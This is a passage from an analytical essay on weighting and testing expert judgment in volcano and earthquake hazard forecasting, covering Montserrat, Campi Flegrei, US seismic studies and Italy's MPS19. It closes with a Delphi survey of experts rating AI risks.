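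Aspinall reduced this ratio by lowering the "power" of the test, which scales down each expert's chi-square figure just as Calleo's correction for related questions does. The ratio was 174 to 1 at a power of one half and 27 to 1 at one third. In the earlier example with two invented experts, a power of one third would cut expert A's share of the weight from 99.5% to about 73%.

Aspinall's reason was that people involved in an elicitation accept a narrower spread more easily. That reason is unrelated to whether the questions overlapped, but a short, hurried test couldn't justify a ratio of 48,000 to 1 anyway. The change had little effect on the pool's statistical accuracy and widened its ranges.

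By 2006, the observatory's staff had been making forecasts for years, but their weights still came from the questions written in 1995. Event forecasts don't fit directly into a model that scores ranges, but the team could have tested the experts on the volcano they were forecasting by asking for ranges on quantities it would soon measure, such as the volume of lava over the next six months.

### What the panel forecast, and how it did

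The British government is responsible for managing the risks that Montserrat's volcano poses to the islanders. It appointed a risk panel, which made its first full assessment in December 1997. In 2003 it replaced the panel with a Scientific Advisory Committee, which still meets. At a typical meeting, the experts judged the probabilities of 10 to 30 scenarios for the next 12 months, such as a large dome collapse or a sideways blast. Analysts then used the pooled probabilities to simulate how many people might die, with and without a larger evacuation zone.

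In a typical question from *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013), experts estimated the probability, given conditions at the time, that the first significant development within a year would be the return of flowing lava. Their pooled answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. Only the 34% can be tested against the outcome, because lava either returns or doesn't.

Aspinall and Wadge reviewed the programme in 2014 and summarized the review a year later. They compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with what happened, using the Brier score, which is the average of

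(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Brier skill score compares the panel with a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (panel's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

A positive value means that the panel did better than the baseline. According to Aspinall, 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%) were positive. Of the 75 forecasts about threats to life, 61 were positive. Both accounts give this as 83%, but 61 out of 75 is 81%, so one of the counts is probably off by one. Of the other 35 forecasts, 23 (66%) were positive.

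How impressive this is depends on the baseline, which Aspinall and Wadge call "uninformed" without giving its probability. If the baseline was 50% for every event, a forecast only had to be on the right side of 50% to beat it, which is easy when most of the hazards are unlikely in any one year. The formula on Aspinall's slides instead uses the event's long-run frequency, which is much harder to beat.

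Counting positive scores also hides how badly the other forecasts missed. Suppose a panel gives ten events a probability of 5% each, and two of them happen. Against a 50% baseline, eight of the ten forecasts have positive skill. But the panel's Brier score is 0.18, which is worse than the 0.16 that someone who knew the long-run frequency would have scored by forecasting 20% every time.

The 110 forecasts were not independent tests. The panel usually met every six months and looked a year ahead, so successive forecasts of the same hazard overlapped by half, and one quiet year could improve the scores of many forecasts at once. The forecasts are good evidence that the panel knew something about the volcano, but weaker evidence on whether it did better than forecasts based on the volcano's own event frequencies. That comparison is the one that matters when choosing between expert judgment and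 the eruption record.

Aspinall notes that the 14 unsuccessful forecasts about threats to life included some important ones, and concludes that the experts were cautious. If so, they gave some dangerous events too high a probability. That is understandable when lives depend on the answer, but it would distort a ranking by expected harm because severity would count twice, first when the experts raised the probability of a severe event and again when the analyst multiplied that probability by the event's severity.

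The volcano has killed nobody since June 1997, but the lack of deaths can't confirm the panel's estimates of deaths, because the authorities kept people away from the dangerous areas. The hazard forecasts don't have this problem, since closing a road doesn't affect whether the dome collapses. AI incidents are more like deaths than dome collapses, because companies that expect an attack will try to prevent it.

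### Estimating how long the eruption would last

The scientists did less well on how long the eruption would last. In March 1997, 15 of them gave a mean estimate of 2.4 more years and an upper limit of about 50 years. Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) warned against taking the 2.4 years literally and said there was no rational basis for predicting the length. Lava continued to erupt, with pauses, until February 2010, almost 13 years later, which was within the range but more than five times the mean.

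Records from other volcanoes had suggested the same thing. When the risk panel met in December 1997, it knew that 167 past dome eruptions worldwide had lasted five years on average, and that those at other Caribbean volcanoes had lasted two to four years. The Caribbean volcanoes turned out to be the worst guide. The worldwide record was more useful for the upper limit than for the mean, because it included a few dome eruptions that had lasted decades.

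The case for replacing expert judgment with statistics is strongest for eruption duration, because well over a hundred eruptions have finished and duration is easy to define. *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions* (Wolpert, Ogburn and Calder, 2016) uses a database of the durations of 177 lava dome eruptions. About 78% had ended within five years, but the rest could be very long. The distribution has a heavy tail, so the longer an eruption has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. The paper's forecasts therefore depend on how long the eruption has already lasted, as well as on the chemistry of the lava.

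Forecasts of how long an eruption will last depend heavily on the shape of the tail. Two curves, simpler than the ones the researchers fitted, illustrate this. Both have 78% of eruptions ending within five years. In the first, an eruption has the same chance of ending each year, however old it is. In the second, which has a heavy tail, the probability of lasting more than t years is 1.41 / (1.41 + t). For an eruption that had already lasted 20 months, as Montserrat's had in March 1997, the first curve gives a 2% chance of at least 13 more years, and the second gives 19%. An analyst who used the first curve would have nearly ruled out the 13 more years that followed, even with the right data.

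### A 2013 forecast after three quiet years

By October 2013, the volcano had been quiet for more than three and a half years, twice as long as any earlier pause. All four earlier pauses had ended with new lava, but they were too short to be a clear guide to this one. Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, asked ten experts when the next eruption would come.

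The team first considered the volcano's long-term behavior. In a "persistent" regime, a volcano spends about as much time erupting as resting, as Soufrière Hills had done since 1995. In an "episodic" regime, the rests are far longer than the eruptions, as they had been in the centuries before. The experts' pooled judgment was that the persistent regime was more than twice as likely as the episodic one, mainly because the volcano was still giving off gas. The team used this judgment to set a prior for the date of the next eruption, then updated it with the experts' reading of the gas, earthquake and ground-movement data.

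| Next eruption | Before the monitoring data | After the monitoring data | If nothing happened for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% | – |
| 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% | – |
| 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% | 61% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% | 39% |

(The last column rescales the third to sum to 100%.)

The monitoring data changed the forecast very little. The odds of an eruption within a year fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the data were only about 1.3 times as likely if no eruption was coming as if one was. When the team asked the experts directly for the probability that nothing significant would happen for 12 months, they gave 67%, almost the same as the 68% from the full calculation. Sheldrake and colleagues accept that this makes it questionable whether the extra complexity was worthwhile, but argue that the full calculation shows where the uncertainty comes from.

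The volcano still hasn't erupted. Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025) reports the committee's finding that activity in November 2025 was low and had changed little since 2019. The experts had given a pause of more than five years a probability of 33%, so the outcome is only weak evidence against their forecast. Repeating the one-year forecast every year would have worked badly, because if the chance of an eruption were 32% each year, twelve quiet years in a row would have a probability of only 1%. But the committee did lower its expectations, and in 2022 it expected no increase in activity over the next year, according to Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee*.

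A long pause does not by itself mean that the eruption is over. The committee had set three conditions in advance for declaring an end, each of which could be checked against measurements. All three had to hold at the same time for at least a year: no low-frequency earthquakes linked to magma, less than 50 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a day, and no ground swelling that could come from pressure at depth. In 2022 the volcano was still emitting about 400 tonnes of sulfur dioxide a day. In 2025 the ground was still swelling, though more slowly, and low-frequency earthquakes had been more common since 2024.

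### The event tree for Campi Flegrei

Several hundred thousand people live inside the Campi Flegrei crater, and about a million live in Naples next to it. Warner Marzocchi, Jacopo Selva and their colleagues developed a Bayesian event tree that splits the probability of an eruption there into three steps:

P(eruption) = P(unrest) × P(magma, given unrest) × P(eruption, given unrest and magma)

Unrest means unusual earthquakes, gas or ground movement, which either magma or hot underground water can cause. If the volcano is already in unrest, the probability of the first step is 1. With a made-up 30% chance that magma is the cause, and a 5% chance that the magma then erupts within a month, the probability of an eruption within the month is 1.5%. Each step is easier to judge than the whole, and an analyst can update each one with different data. For instance, an episode that dies away is evidence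 about the last step only if magma was involved.

*Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* describes how the tree treats each of these probabilities as uncertain and gives it a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with parameters a and b has a mean of a / (a + b). After n past cases, of which k had the event, the mean becomes

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

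The prior is therefore worth a + b cases, much as the gamma prior for pipe breaks was worth a number of reactor-years. If experts give a mean m and a standard deviation s, then

a + b = m(1 − m) / s² − 1

The Montserrat forecast can serve as a worked example of such a step, because Sheldrake and colleagues also used beta distributions. Their one-year probability of an eruption had a mean of 0.32 and a standard deviation of 0.13, which makes it worth 0.32 × 0.68 / 0.0169 − 1, or about 12 cases, 3.8 of them with an eruption. Adding the 12 quiet years up to late 2025 gives

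(3.8 + 0) / (12 + 12) = 0.16

The record halves the experts' estimate, from 32% to 16% a year, but 16% is probably still much too high. In the same 2013 study, the experts gave a 61% chance of an eruption in the next 25 years if the first five years were quiet, which is only about 4% a year. The beta update is correct if the yearly chance is constant. But the experts had allowed for the possibility that the volcano had changed its behavior, in which case a long silence should lower the estimate much more. Their most useful contribution was this idea of two regimes, which a single probability with a range around it leaves out.

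### Why experts set the alarm levels

When Campi Flegrei is in unrest, the event tree gives more weight to the monitoring data. For each measurement, the experts choose a lower and an upper threshold and a weight. With invented thresholds of 5 and 15 millimeters a month for ground uplift, 3 millimeters would be normal, 10 would count as half an anomaly, and 20 would count as a full one. The probability that magma is moving rises with the number of anomalies and their weights.

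Ideally, an analyst would set the thresholds by comparing past unrest that led to eruptions with past unrest that didn't. Campi Flegrei has no instrument records of unrest that led to an eruption, because its last eruption came centuries before modern instruments. Marzocchi and colleagues (2024) note that most volcanoes still lack rich and complete databases of unrest, which is one reason for relying on expert judgment.

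About 40 experts spent more than four years on the first version of the rules, holding open elicitation sessions and debating which measurements mattered. They worked while Campi Flegrei was fairly quiet so that other scientists could examine the rules before an emergency and nobody would have to write them during one. Setting rules in advance is the main difference from Montserrat, where the experts gave new probabilities at each meeting. Fixed rules make it harder to explain away an unwelcome signal, but a badly chosen threshold stays in use until the next elicitation.

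Ferrara, Selva and colleagues, in *Forecasting the evolution of the current unrest of Campi Flegrei*, applied the rules from the sixth elicitation, held in 2015, to the unrest that began with a slow uplift in 2005. They found that the chance of magma moving at shallow depth was not negligible, but that the monthly probability of an eruption stayed about the same. The probability may really have been stable, or the rules may be too insensitive to detect a change. The absence of an eruption can't show which is true, because over 20 years, or 240 monthly forecasts, the chance of seeing no eruption is 98% if the monthly probability is 1 in 10,000, 79% if it is 1 in 1,000, and still 9% if it is 1 in 100.

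An assessment can also count the same evidence several times. In the Montserrat study, experts who saw the gas data as a sign of growing eruption potential tended to see the earthquakes and ground movement the same way, although the calculation treated the three as separate evidence. At Campi Flegrei, a single underground process can lift the ground, set off earthquakes and change the gas together. Three anomalies may then provide little more evidence than one, and finding out whether they do requires data from eruptions, or at least from many episodes of unrest.

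Researchers presented a newer event tree for Campi Flegrei in 2026. It uses a different method to interpret warning signs, but it still depends on elicitation to take account of competing models.

### When to borrow records from other volcanoes

Forecasters can fill some of the gaps in an event tree with cases from similar volcanoes. This assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning a forecaster who knew only how similar the volcanoes looked would have no reason to expect one to behave differently from another.

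Experts disagree about how much to trust evidence from comparable volcanoes. After the 2013 elicitation, Sheldrake and colleagues had the ten experts and two observers rate several sources of evidence from 1 (unimportant) to 7 (very important). A report on comparable volcanoes averaged 3.5, while the monitoring data from Soufrière Hills since 1995 averaged 6.1. Observatory staff tended to favor their own volcano's data, while academics were more likely to value both kinds of evidence. The experts agreed fairly well on what would happen if the volcano stayed in its recent pattern, but gave scattered answers when they had to imagine it following the other pattern.

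Borrowing can work even if volcanoes differ, provided the analyst measures how much they differ. Suppose that, across many similar volcanoes, an average of 20% of unrest episodes end in an eruption, and that the true figure varies between volcanoes with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. By the formula above, the borrowed record is then worth

0.2 × 0.8 / 0.15² − 1 = 6.1 cases

for a new volcano. It makes no difference whether the database holds a hundred episodes or ten thousand, because more data from other volcanoes can't show where this one lies in the spread. If the new volcano then goes through three episodes without an eruption, the estimate falls from 20% to 13%. An analyst who treated 100 borrowed episodes as if they had happened at the volcano itself would get 19%, and would hardly learn from its own behavior.

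The first step is therefore to estimate how much the volcanoes differ from one another. One check is to leave out each volcano in turn, predict its record from the others, and see whether the errors are larger than chance would produce. If they are, the records borrowed from the other volcanoes should carry less weight. With only three or four comparable volcanoes, the estimate of their differences is so uncertain that the analyst has to rely on judgment. A small group of neighboring volcanoes can also be misleading, as the Caribbean eruption durations show.

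The borrowed record must also be complete. Databases nearly always include episodes that end in an eruption, but they may miss those that fade away. If 20 of 100 episodes led to eruptions and observers recorded only half of the other 80, the database would show 20 eruptions in 60 episodes, or 33% instead of 20%. Better agreement between the volcanoes would not rule out this error, because the same gap could affect all of them.

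The exposure behind a base rate also has to match the case being judged. In late 1997, the Montserrat panel considered an eruption about 100 times as intense as the largest so far. Roughly one eruption of that size happens worldwide every 25 years, and about 1,500 volcanoes might produce one, so the average rate is 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year. The right figure for Soufrière Hills could be much higher, because it was already erupting and most of those volcanoes are dormant at any given time. But its magma was stiff with crystals, unlike the magma that usually feeds such eruptions, which suggested a lower figure. The experts started from the worldwide rate and adjusted it for both facts, without ruling the event out. No eruption of that size followed, but the probability was so low that this was the likely outcome whether they had adjusted the rate up or down.

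## Earthquake hazard: expert models tested against short records

The Montserrat panel could check many of its forecasts within a year. Earthquake scientists rarely can, because they estimate shaking so strong that a typical site feels it only once in centuries. In the 1980s, two groups of American experts produced very different estimates for the same places, and no record was long enough to show which group was right.

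### What a seismic hazard estimate says

A seismic hazard estimate gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Analysts often measure shaking as peak ground acceleration, in units of g, the acceleration due to gravity. Building codes commonly use the level that a site has a 10% chance of exceeding in 50 years, which means exceeding it once in 475 years on average.

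The calculation needs two kinds of model. An earthquake rate model gives the yearly number of earthquakes of each size in each area. A ground-motion model gives the shaking to expect at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. For each possible earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly rate by the probability that it would shake the site beyond the chosen level, and adds up the results.

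Experts supply much of the input because large earthquakes are rare. In the eastern United States, according to Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, scientists don't understand even the sources and mechanisms of earthquakes well. They have a few decades of instrument readings and about 300 years of historical reports, so they estimate the rate of large earthquakes from that of small ones with the Gutenberg-Richter relationship:

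log N = a − b × m

Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or more. When b is close to 1, earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. Experts judge the values of a and b for each area, its boundaries, and the largest earthquake it can produce.

### Two studies and one outlying expert

The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to estimate the hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. Livermore used 11 experts on earthquake rates and five on ground motion. A group of power companies paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) for a parallel study. EPRI used six teams of experts for the rates, and its own analysts weighted three ground-motion models. At most sites, the two studies' mean hazards differed significantly, but their medians differed much less.

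One reason was that a Livermore ground-motion expert, known as Expert 5, gave estimates far above those of the other four. An outlier like this, or like Panelist C in the pipe-break study, raises the mean far more than the median. If four experts put the yearly probability of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 50 in 100,000, the mean is 10.8 in 100,000 but the median is 1 in 100,000.

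The US Department of Energy (DOE) had to decide whether to include Expert 5's input in hazard estimates for its own nuclear sites. One draft of its guidance left him out, and the next put him back in. A reviewer of that later draft objected that including him raised the estimated acceleration by 25% to 40% (DOE, 1992). DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) left him out again. It started from the median curves of both studies and used a correction factor of 1.65 to 1.80 to approximate a mean.

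DOE supported this choice with preliminary new Livermore results for its Savannah River site, which were closer to the old results without Expert 5 than to those with him. But Expert 5 had since changed his ground-motion model, and the new results used the revised version. The comparison shows that he had moved toward his colleagues, which is weak evidence that they had been right.

The questionnaire caused a different problem for the experts on earthquake rates. They had to give a and b separately, each with an uncertainty, although errors in the two are related. An expert who knows how often small earthquakes occur can't raise b without also raising a. Suppose an expert knows both b and the logarithm of the rate at magnitude 3.75 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rate at magnitude 6 is then uncertain by a factor of 1.8. If the analyst treats a and b as unrelated, the factor rises to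 5.2. The median rate stays the same, but very high values more than triple the mean.

Livermore interviewed the experts again in 1992 and 1993, as Sobel describes in *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*. This time it showed them curves based on observed earthquakes and asked for the rates at two magnitudes instead of a and b. Their preferred rates hardly changed, but their uncertainties shrank considerably. The new rate and ground-motion estimates together cut the mean hazard at 0.2 g by a factor of 5 to 30 and brought Livermore's results closer to EPRI's. The new rate estimates alone accounted for a factor of about five.

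Asking a better question therefore changed the answer more than decades of new records could have, because most sites would go 30 years without strong shaking whether the yearly probability of such shaking was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

Even the revised estimates depend on the choice of average. At the Arkansas plant, the mean yearly probability of shaking above about 0.15 g was 20 in 100,000, and the median was 5.6 in 100,000. For shaking of about 1 g, the mean was ten times the median.

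### SSHAC's case for judged integration

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which wrote the 1997 recommendations. The committee concluded that differences like the gap between the two studies came mainly from how analysts had collected and combined expert judgments, and less from disagreements about earthquakes. It did not try to determine which study was correct, and no one had fully explained the gap.

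Livermore had deliberately kept discussion among its experts to a minimum. For the most complex questions, SSHAC instead recommended a panel whose members share their data, explain their models and challenge one another. A "technical facilitator/integrator", who can be one person or a small team, leads the panel. Each expert first gives a personal estimate with its uncertainty, then estimates what the whole community of informed scientists would conclude if it had gone through the same process. The integrator is responsible for combining the answers into one distribution that represents that community.

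The panel doesn't have to agree on the science. In SSHAC's trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model to use if they could pick only one, but they gave very similar weights when asked to weight all the models.

Equal weights are the usual result, but SSHAC requires that the experts be equally credible, rely on shared information to the same degree, and form a fair sample of the wider community. The last condition lets the integrator give outliers less weight. Budnitz and colleagues mention an expert who was certain of earthquakes of the highest intensity on the Mercalli scale throughout the northwestern United States. With equal weights on a panel of five, this expert would get a fifth of the weight. If only one specialist in a hundred would agree, SSHAC would allow a weight of 1/100. In the five-expert example above, giving the outlier a weight of 1/100 would cut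 the mean from 10.8 to 1.5 in 100,000.

The committee had several reasons for not setting unequal weights by formula. A regulator would have to defend both the choice of best expert and the exact weights. Budnitz and colleagues grant that formulas are transparent and easy to check, but argue that the existing ones left out important factors. A formula also ignores the experts' reasons. Suppose two experts disagree only because one accepts a piece of evidence that the other considers irrelevant. An integrator may conclude that the evidence matters for moderate values but not for very low ones, and draw a combined curve that follows one expert in the first range and the other in the second, which no single pair of weights would produce.

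SSHAC treats high and low outliers unequally. The committee advises against reducing the weight of an expert whose estimate is unusually low, because a low estimate barely affects the mean and isn't worth arguing over. If integrators reduce the weight only of experts with high estimates, their corrections can only lower the mean hazard. A safety team that adopts this rule should at least report the result with and without the corrections.

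### Would it be better to score the experts?

Supporters of the Classical Model have a good way to identify the best expert, by measuring performance on questions with known answers. SSHAC selects panelists partly by professional reputation, which Hemming and colleagues found to be a poor guide to performance.

The stronger argument for scoring is that a whole community can be wrong. If most specialists share a mistaken belief, even a perfect summary of their views will contain the mistake. SSHAC defines an outlier as someone whose estimate is far from the others and who can't support it with solid data or reasoning, but the integrator and the other panelists decide whether the support is solid. A lone expert with a correct but unpopular theory could end up with a weight of 1/100. Good scores on test questions would be some independent evidence in that expert's favor.

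For the eastern United States, though, the questions with known answers mostly concern small and moderate earthquakes. An expert who predicts their shaking well may still be wrong about the largest possible earthquake. Expert weights based on about ten questions are also unstable, as the ice-sheet study showed. A sensible compromise is to let the panel discuss and the integrator combine their judgments, but also to test the combined distribution on quantities whose values the panel doesn't yet know. This would test the integrator's judgment in the same way as an expert's.

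SSHAC's approach also depends on panelists willing to change their minds. The rules for a hazard study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, allowed the removal of an expert who championed one model to the exclusion of all others. This rule protects the panel from advocates who ignore evidence, but it could also be used to remove a well-informed dissenter, so the reasons for any removal need to be on record.

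A National Academies review panel took SSHAC's main message to be that careful choice of experts and skillful facilitation improve a study. American regulators have kept the approach. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009) draws on experience with the two most demanding of SSHAC's four levels of study. The NRC later published practical advice based on 15 years of use, and *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) brought the guidance up to date. Some questions can be studied without a full panel. In 2021, NRC staff took part in a second-level study of how local ground conditions change shaking.

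### Why a short record rarely refutes an estimate

If experts correctly estimate that a site has a 10% chance of exceeding some level of shaking in 50 years, there is a 90% chance that a 50-year record will show no exceedance. A record with no exceedances would have to cover about 1,400 years to justify rejecting the estimate as too high at the 5% level. A single exceedance in 50 years isn't decisive either, because it has about a 10% chance of happening if the estimate is right. Two independent exceedances would be strong evidence that the estimate is too low, because the chance of that is only about 0.5% if the estimate is right, but a large earthquake and its aftershock wouldn't be independent.

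Combining many sites helps less than one might expect. If 50 stations each have 30 years of records and the map is right, each station has a 6% chance of exceeding its 10%-in-50-years level, so about three should do so. Assuming for now that the stations are independent, an analyst who wants to keep the risk of rejecting a correct map below 5% would reject it only if seven or more stations exceeded their levels. If exceedances were twice as frequent as the map implied, the analyst would reject it only 38% of the time.

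The analyst can test a weaker level of shaking that each site has a 30% chance of exceeding in 50 years. With records from the same 50 stations, the analyst would then detect a doubled rate about 80% of the time. But this tests the part of the hazard curve where events are common, and a map that is right about moderate shaking can still be wrong about the strong shaking that destroys buildings.

One earthquake shakes many stations, so the stations are not independent. In an extreme case, the 50 stations might form ten groups of five that always exceed their levels together. The rule of seven would then reject a correct map 12% of the time and detect a doubled rate 34% of the time. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms below 5% would cut the chance of detecting a doubled rate to 11%. AI incidents can also be linked, since one flaw in a widely used model can cause failures at many companies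 at once.

### How Italy combined expert judgment with test results

About a hundred researchers contributed to MPS19, Italy's national earthquake hazard model. In *The new Italian Seismic Hazard Model (MPS19)*, Meletti, Marzocchi and colleagues (2021) explain how the researchers weighted its parts. Italy's previous model used expert judgment largely to add caution. For MPS19, the researchers left caution to the people who make decisions about risk, which avoids counting severity twice, a problem that may have affected the Montserrat forecasts.

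Working groups built 11 earthquake rate models independently of one another. Five divide Italy into source areas (MA), two rely on known faults (MF), two smooth the pattern of past earthquakes (MS), and two use GPS measurements of how the ground is deforming (MG). Each got one weight for how well it matched past earthquakes and another from a panel of independent experts:

final weight = test weight × expert weight / C

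where C makes the final weights sum to one. A model that failed completely on either count would get no weight.

| Rate model | Expert weight | Test weight | Final weight | Regions failed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA1 | 9.6% | 14.4% | 13% | 0 |
| MA2 | 5.4% | 3.0% | 2% | 1 |
| MA3 | 5.4% | 8.3% | 4% | 1 |
| MA4 | 22.4% | 11.4% | 25% | 0 |
| MA5 | 2.0% | 8.3% | 2% | 1 |
| MF1 | 11.7% | 11.4% | 13% | 2 |
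| MF2 | 7.6% | 11.4% | 8% | 0 |
| MS1 | 21.9% | 11.4% | 24% | 0 |
| MS2 | 5.0% | 14.4% | 7% | 1 |
| MG1 | 5.3% | 3.0% | 1% | 1 |
| MG2 | 3.8% | 3.0% | 1% | 3 |

The tests reduced the weights that the experts had given MA2 and the two GPS models by about 70%, and raised those of MA1 and MS2 by almost 40%. But MA4, MS1, MF1 and MF2 all had the same test weight, so their weights relative to one another are still those the experts chose. These four models have 70% of the final weight.

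The test results shifted about 12% of the total weight away from where the experts had put it. An analyst who started from the test weights and then added expert judgment would have shifted 27%. Expert judgment therefore influenced the final weights more than the data did, even though the modelers wanted to reduce its role.

MA4, the experts' favorite, takes most of its settings from data but also relies on expert judgment or special assumptions in a few cases (Visini, Meletti and colleagues, 2022, *An updated area-source seismogenic model (MA4) for seismic hazard of Italy*). Five of MA4's six authors also co-wrote the paper on the national model, which is a good reason to have independent experts set the weights.

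The GPS models may have received low test weights partly because most of the other models draw on the earthquake catalog that the researchers then used for testing. Meletti and colleagues acknowledge that the tests probably underrate models that didn't use those data, and they give this as one reason for including expert judgment. Another is that the catalog may be too short to cover a full cycle of earthquakes.

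All 11 models passed the national tests, which compared the number and location of predicted earthquakes with the catalog. Seven models failed in at least one of the seven regions, for a total of ten failures. If each of the two tests had a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce seven or eight failures on average. When a model failed in a region, the team replaced the model's total earthquake rate there with the average of the models that had passed, but left its national weight unchanged. MF1 failed in two regions and still has 13% of the weight.

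### Scores based on ranks limit the influence of data

The test weights seem to come from ranks, because they exactly match what 11 models could get if a team ranked them on two scores and added up the points. Under such a system, the highest possible test weight is 11 times the lowest, however much better one model fits the data. Another thousand years of earthquake records would make the ranks more reliable but would not raise this limit. Like the fixed quarter-weight in the OWASP list, the limit keeps the data's influence from growing as the record gets longer.

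The team did use ranks for the ground-motion models. It compared 16 candidates with recorded shaking, gave each one points for its rank on three scores, and kept the top three. A model fitted to Italian records came first, with a test weight of 37%, and a worldwide model came third, with 30%. The experts also preferred the Italian model, and its final weight was 45%.

Bayes' rule would have favored one of these two models much more strongly than the test weights did. On rock sites, the Italian model's log-likelihood score was better by 0.09 per record. If the score is in bits, as is usual for this measure, 100 independent records would favor the Italian model by about 550 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 under the test weights.

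The truth is probably somewhere between these figures. Records from the same earthquake are related, so 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent ones. The Italian model had also been fitted to some of the records used in the test. The team prepared a set of newer records to check for this advantage, but based the weights on points from two other sets. It would be better to apply Bayes' rule only to new data and to count groups of related records as fewer observations.

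For deep earthquakes under the southern Tyrrhenian Sea, the experts gave two ground-motion models equal weight, and the test results changed the weights to 53% and 47%. The most dangerous cases could not be tested adequately, because there were too few data to check the rate models for earthquakes above magnitude 7 or to compare ground-motion models within 10 kilometers of an earthquake. The weights for those cases still come from a mixture of expert judgment and the models' performance on less extreme events.

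### Testing the finished Italian map

Meletti and colleagues then tested the complete model against two records of shaking. The first came from stations that had operated for at least 30 years. They scaled down the readings from softer ground, which shakes more than rock, and counted how many stations had recorded shaking above the levels that, according to the model, had a 10% and a 30% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The counts were consistent with the map at both levels.

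To limit dependence, the researchers used only stations at least 30 kilometers apart and treated these as independent. They call the test conservative because linked stations would make the count more variable, so a map that passes under the assumption of independence would also pass without it. That is true, but the added variability also makes a bad map harder to detect, so passing is weaker evidence for the map than it would be with truly independent stations.

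The second record covers several centuries of damage reports from 27 sites, again at least 30 kilometers apart. The team counted reports of intensity 6 or more on a scale based on the effects of shaking, and kept only the highest intensity from each earthquake so that none counted twice. The map predicts acceleration, so they converted its results to intensities, trying two conversion formulas and two types of ground. The total number of reports matched the model, but at some sites the counts for intensity 7 or less did not, mostly when the team assumed the site was on rock.

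This longer record makes the test more sensitive but less independent, because the historical part of the earthquake catalog also rests on damage reports, and most of the rate models use that catalog. Meletti and colleagues therefore describe the tests as checks of consistency with past data and reserve the word "validation" for tests on future data. In higher-hazard areas, the component models' estimates typically had a standard deviation of 15% to 30% of their mean. Tests against thirty years of station records often miss an error of 100%, so they are unlikely to detect one of 30%.

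The model leaves out aftershocks, which makes the earthquakes it counts closer to independent but understates the shaking people experience. When the team added foreshocks and aftershocks back in, the expected acceleration at the 10%-in-50-years level rose by 20% to 25% in the areas of highest hazard. An earthquake and its aftershocks are close to one observation when testing a model, even though they can damage the same building several times.

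### Updating the hazard at a single site

MPS19 used past shaking to check the finished map but did not update the map with it. In *Probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, Selva and Sandri (2013) used Bayes' rule to combine a conventional hazard model for the Emilia-Romagna region of northern Italy with historical reports of shaking. In their method, the analyst also states how reliable each model is. Albarello and D'Amico (2015) argue that expert weighting and testing against observations can be parts of one Bayesian analysis.

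The combined estimate depends on how reliable the analyst considers the model, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a model gives a site a 10% chance of strong shaking in 50 years, and a 400-year record has such shaking in two of its eight 50-year periods. If the analyst counts the model as equivalent to 20 periods of observation, the beta formula used for Campi Flegrei gives (2 + 2) / (20 + 8), or 14%. Counting it as five periods gives 19%, and counting it as 100 gives 11%.

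The analyst can't get the right number of periods from the site's own record, because eight periods are too few to show how reliable the model is. The model's performance at many other sites is a better source, provided the analyst allows for earthquakes that shook several of them. The update also counts the site's historical earthquakes twice if they were already used to estimate the model's local rates.

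## What AI expert panels and AI incident databases can supply

AI has large expert panels and incident databases, but the panels rarely answer test questions and the databases rarely record exposure. Seismologists can at least test their models against a catalog of past earthquakes and a map of where the seismic stations were.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. The team invited 826 people from its own database and through referrals, and 163 took part. The other 109 or so participants apparently came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be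 more worried than other experts.

The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. Before revising their answers, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, along with the written comments and AI-generated summaries of them. Because the experts rated only risks in their own fields, the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, covering the five years to late 2030. The scale includes ten kinds of harm. "Catastrophic" means, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or global democratic collapse. Experts did this once assuming no new safety measures and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. The team then took the plain average of the answers, which makes the result an equal-weight pool. These are the five risks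 with the highest mean severity if nothing new is done:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
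| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

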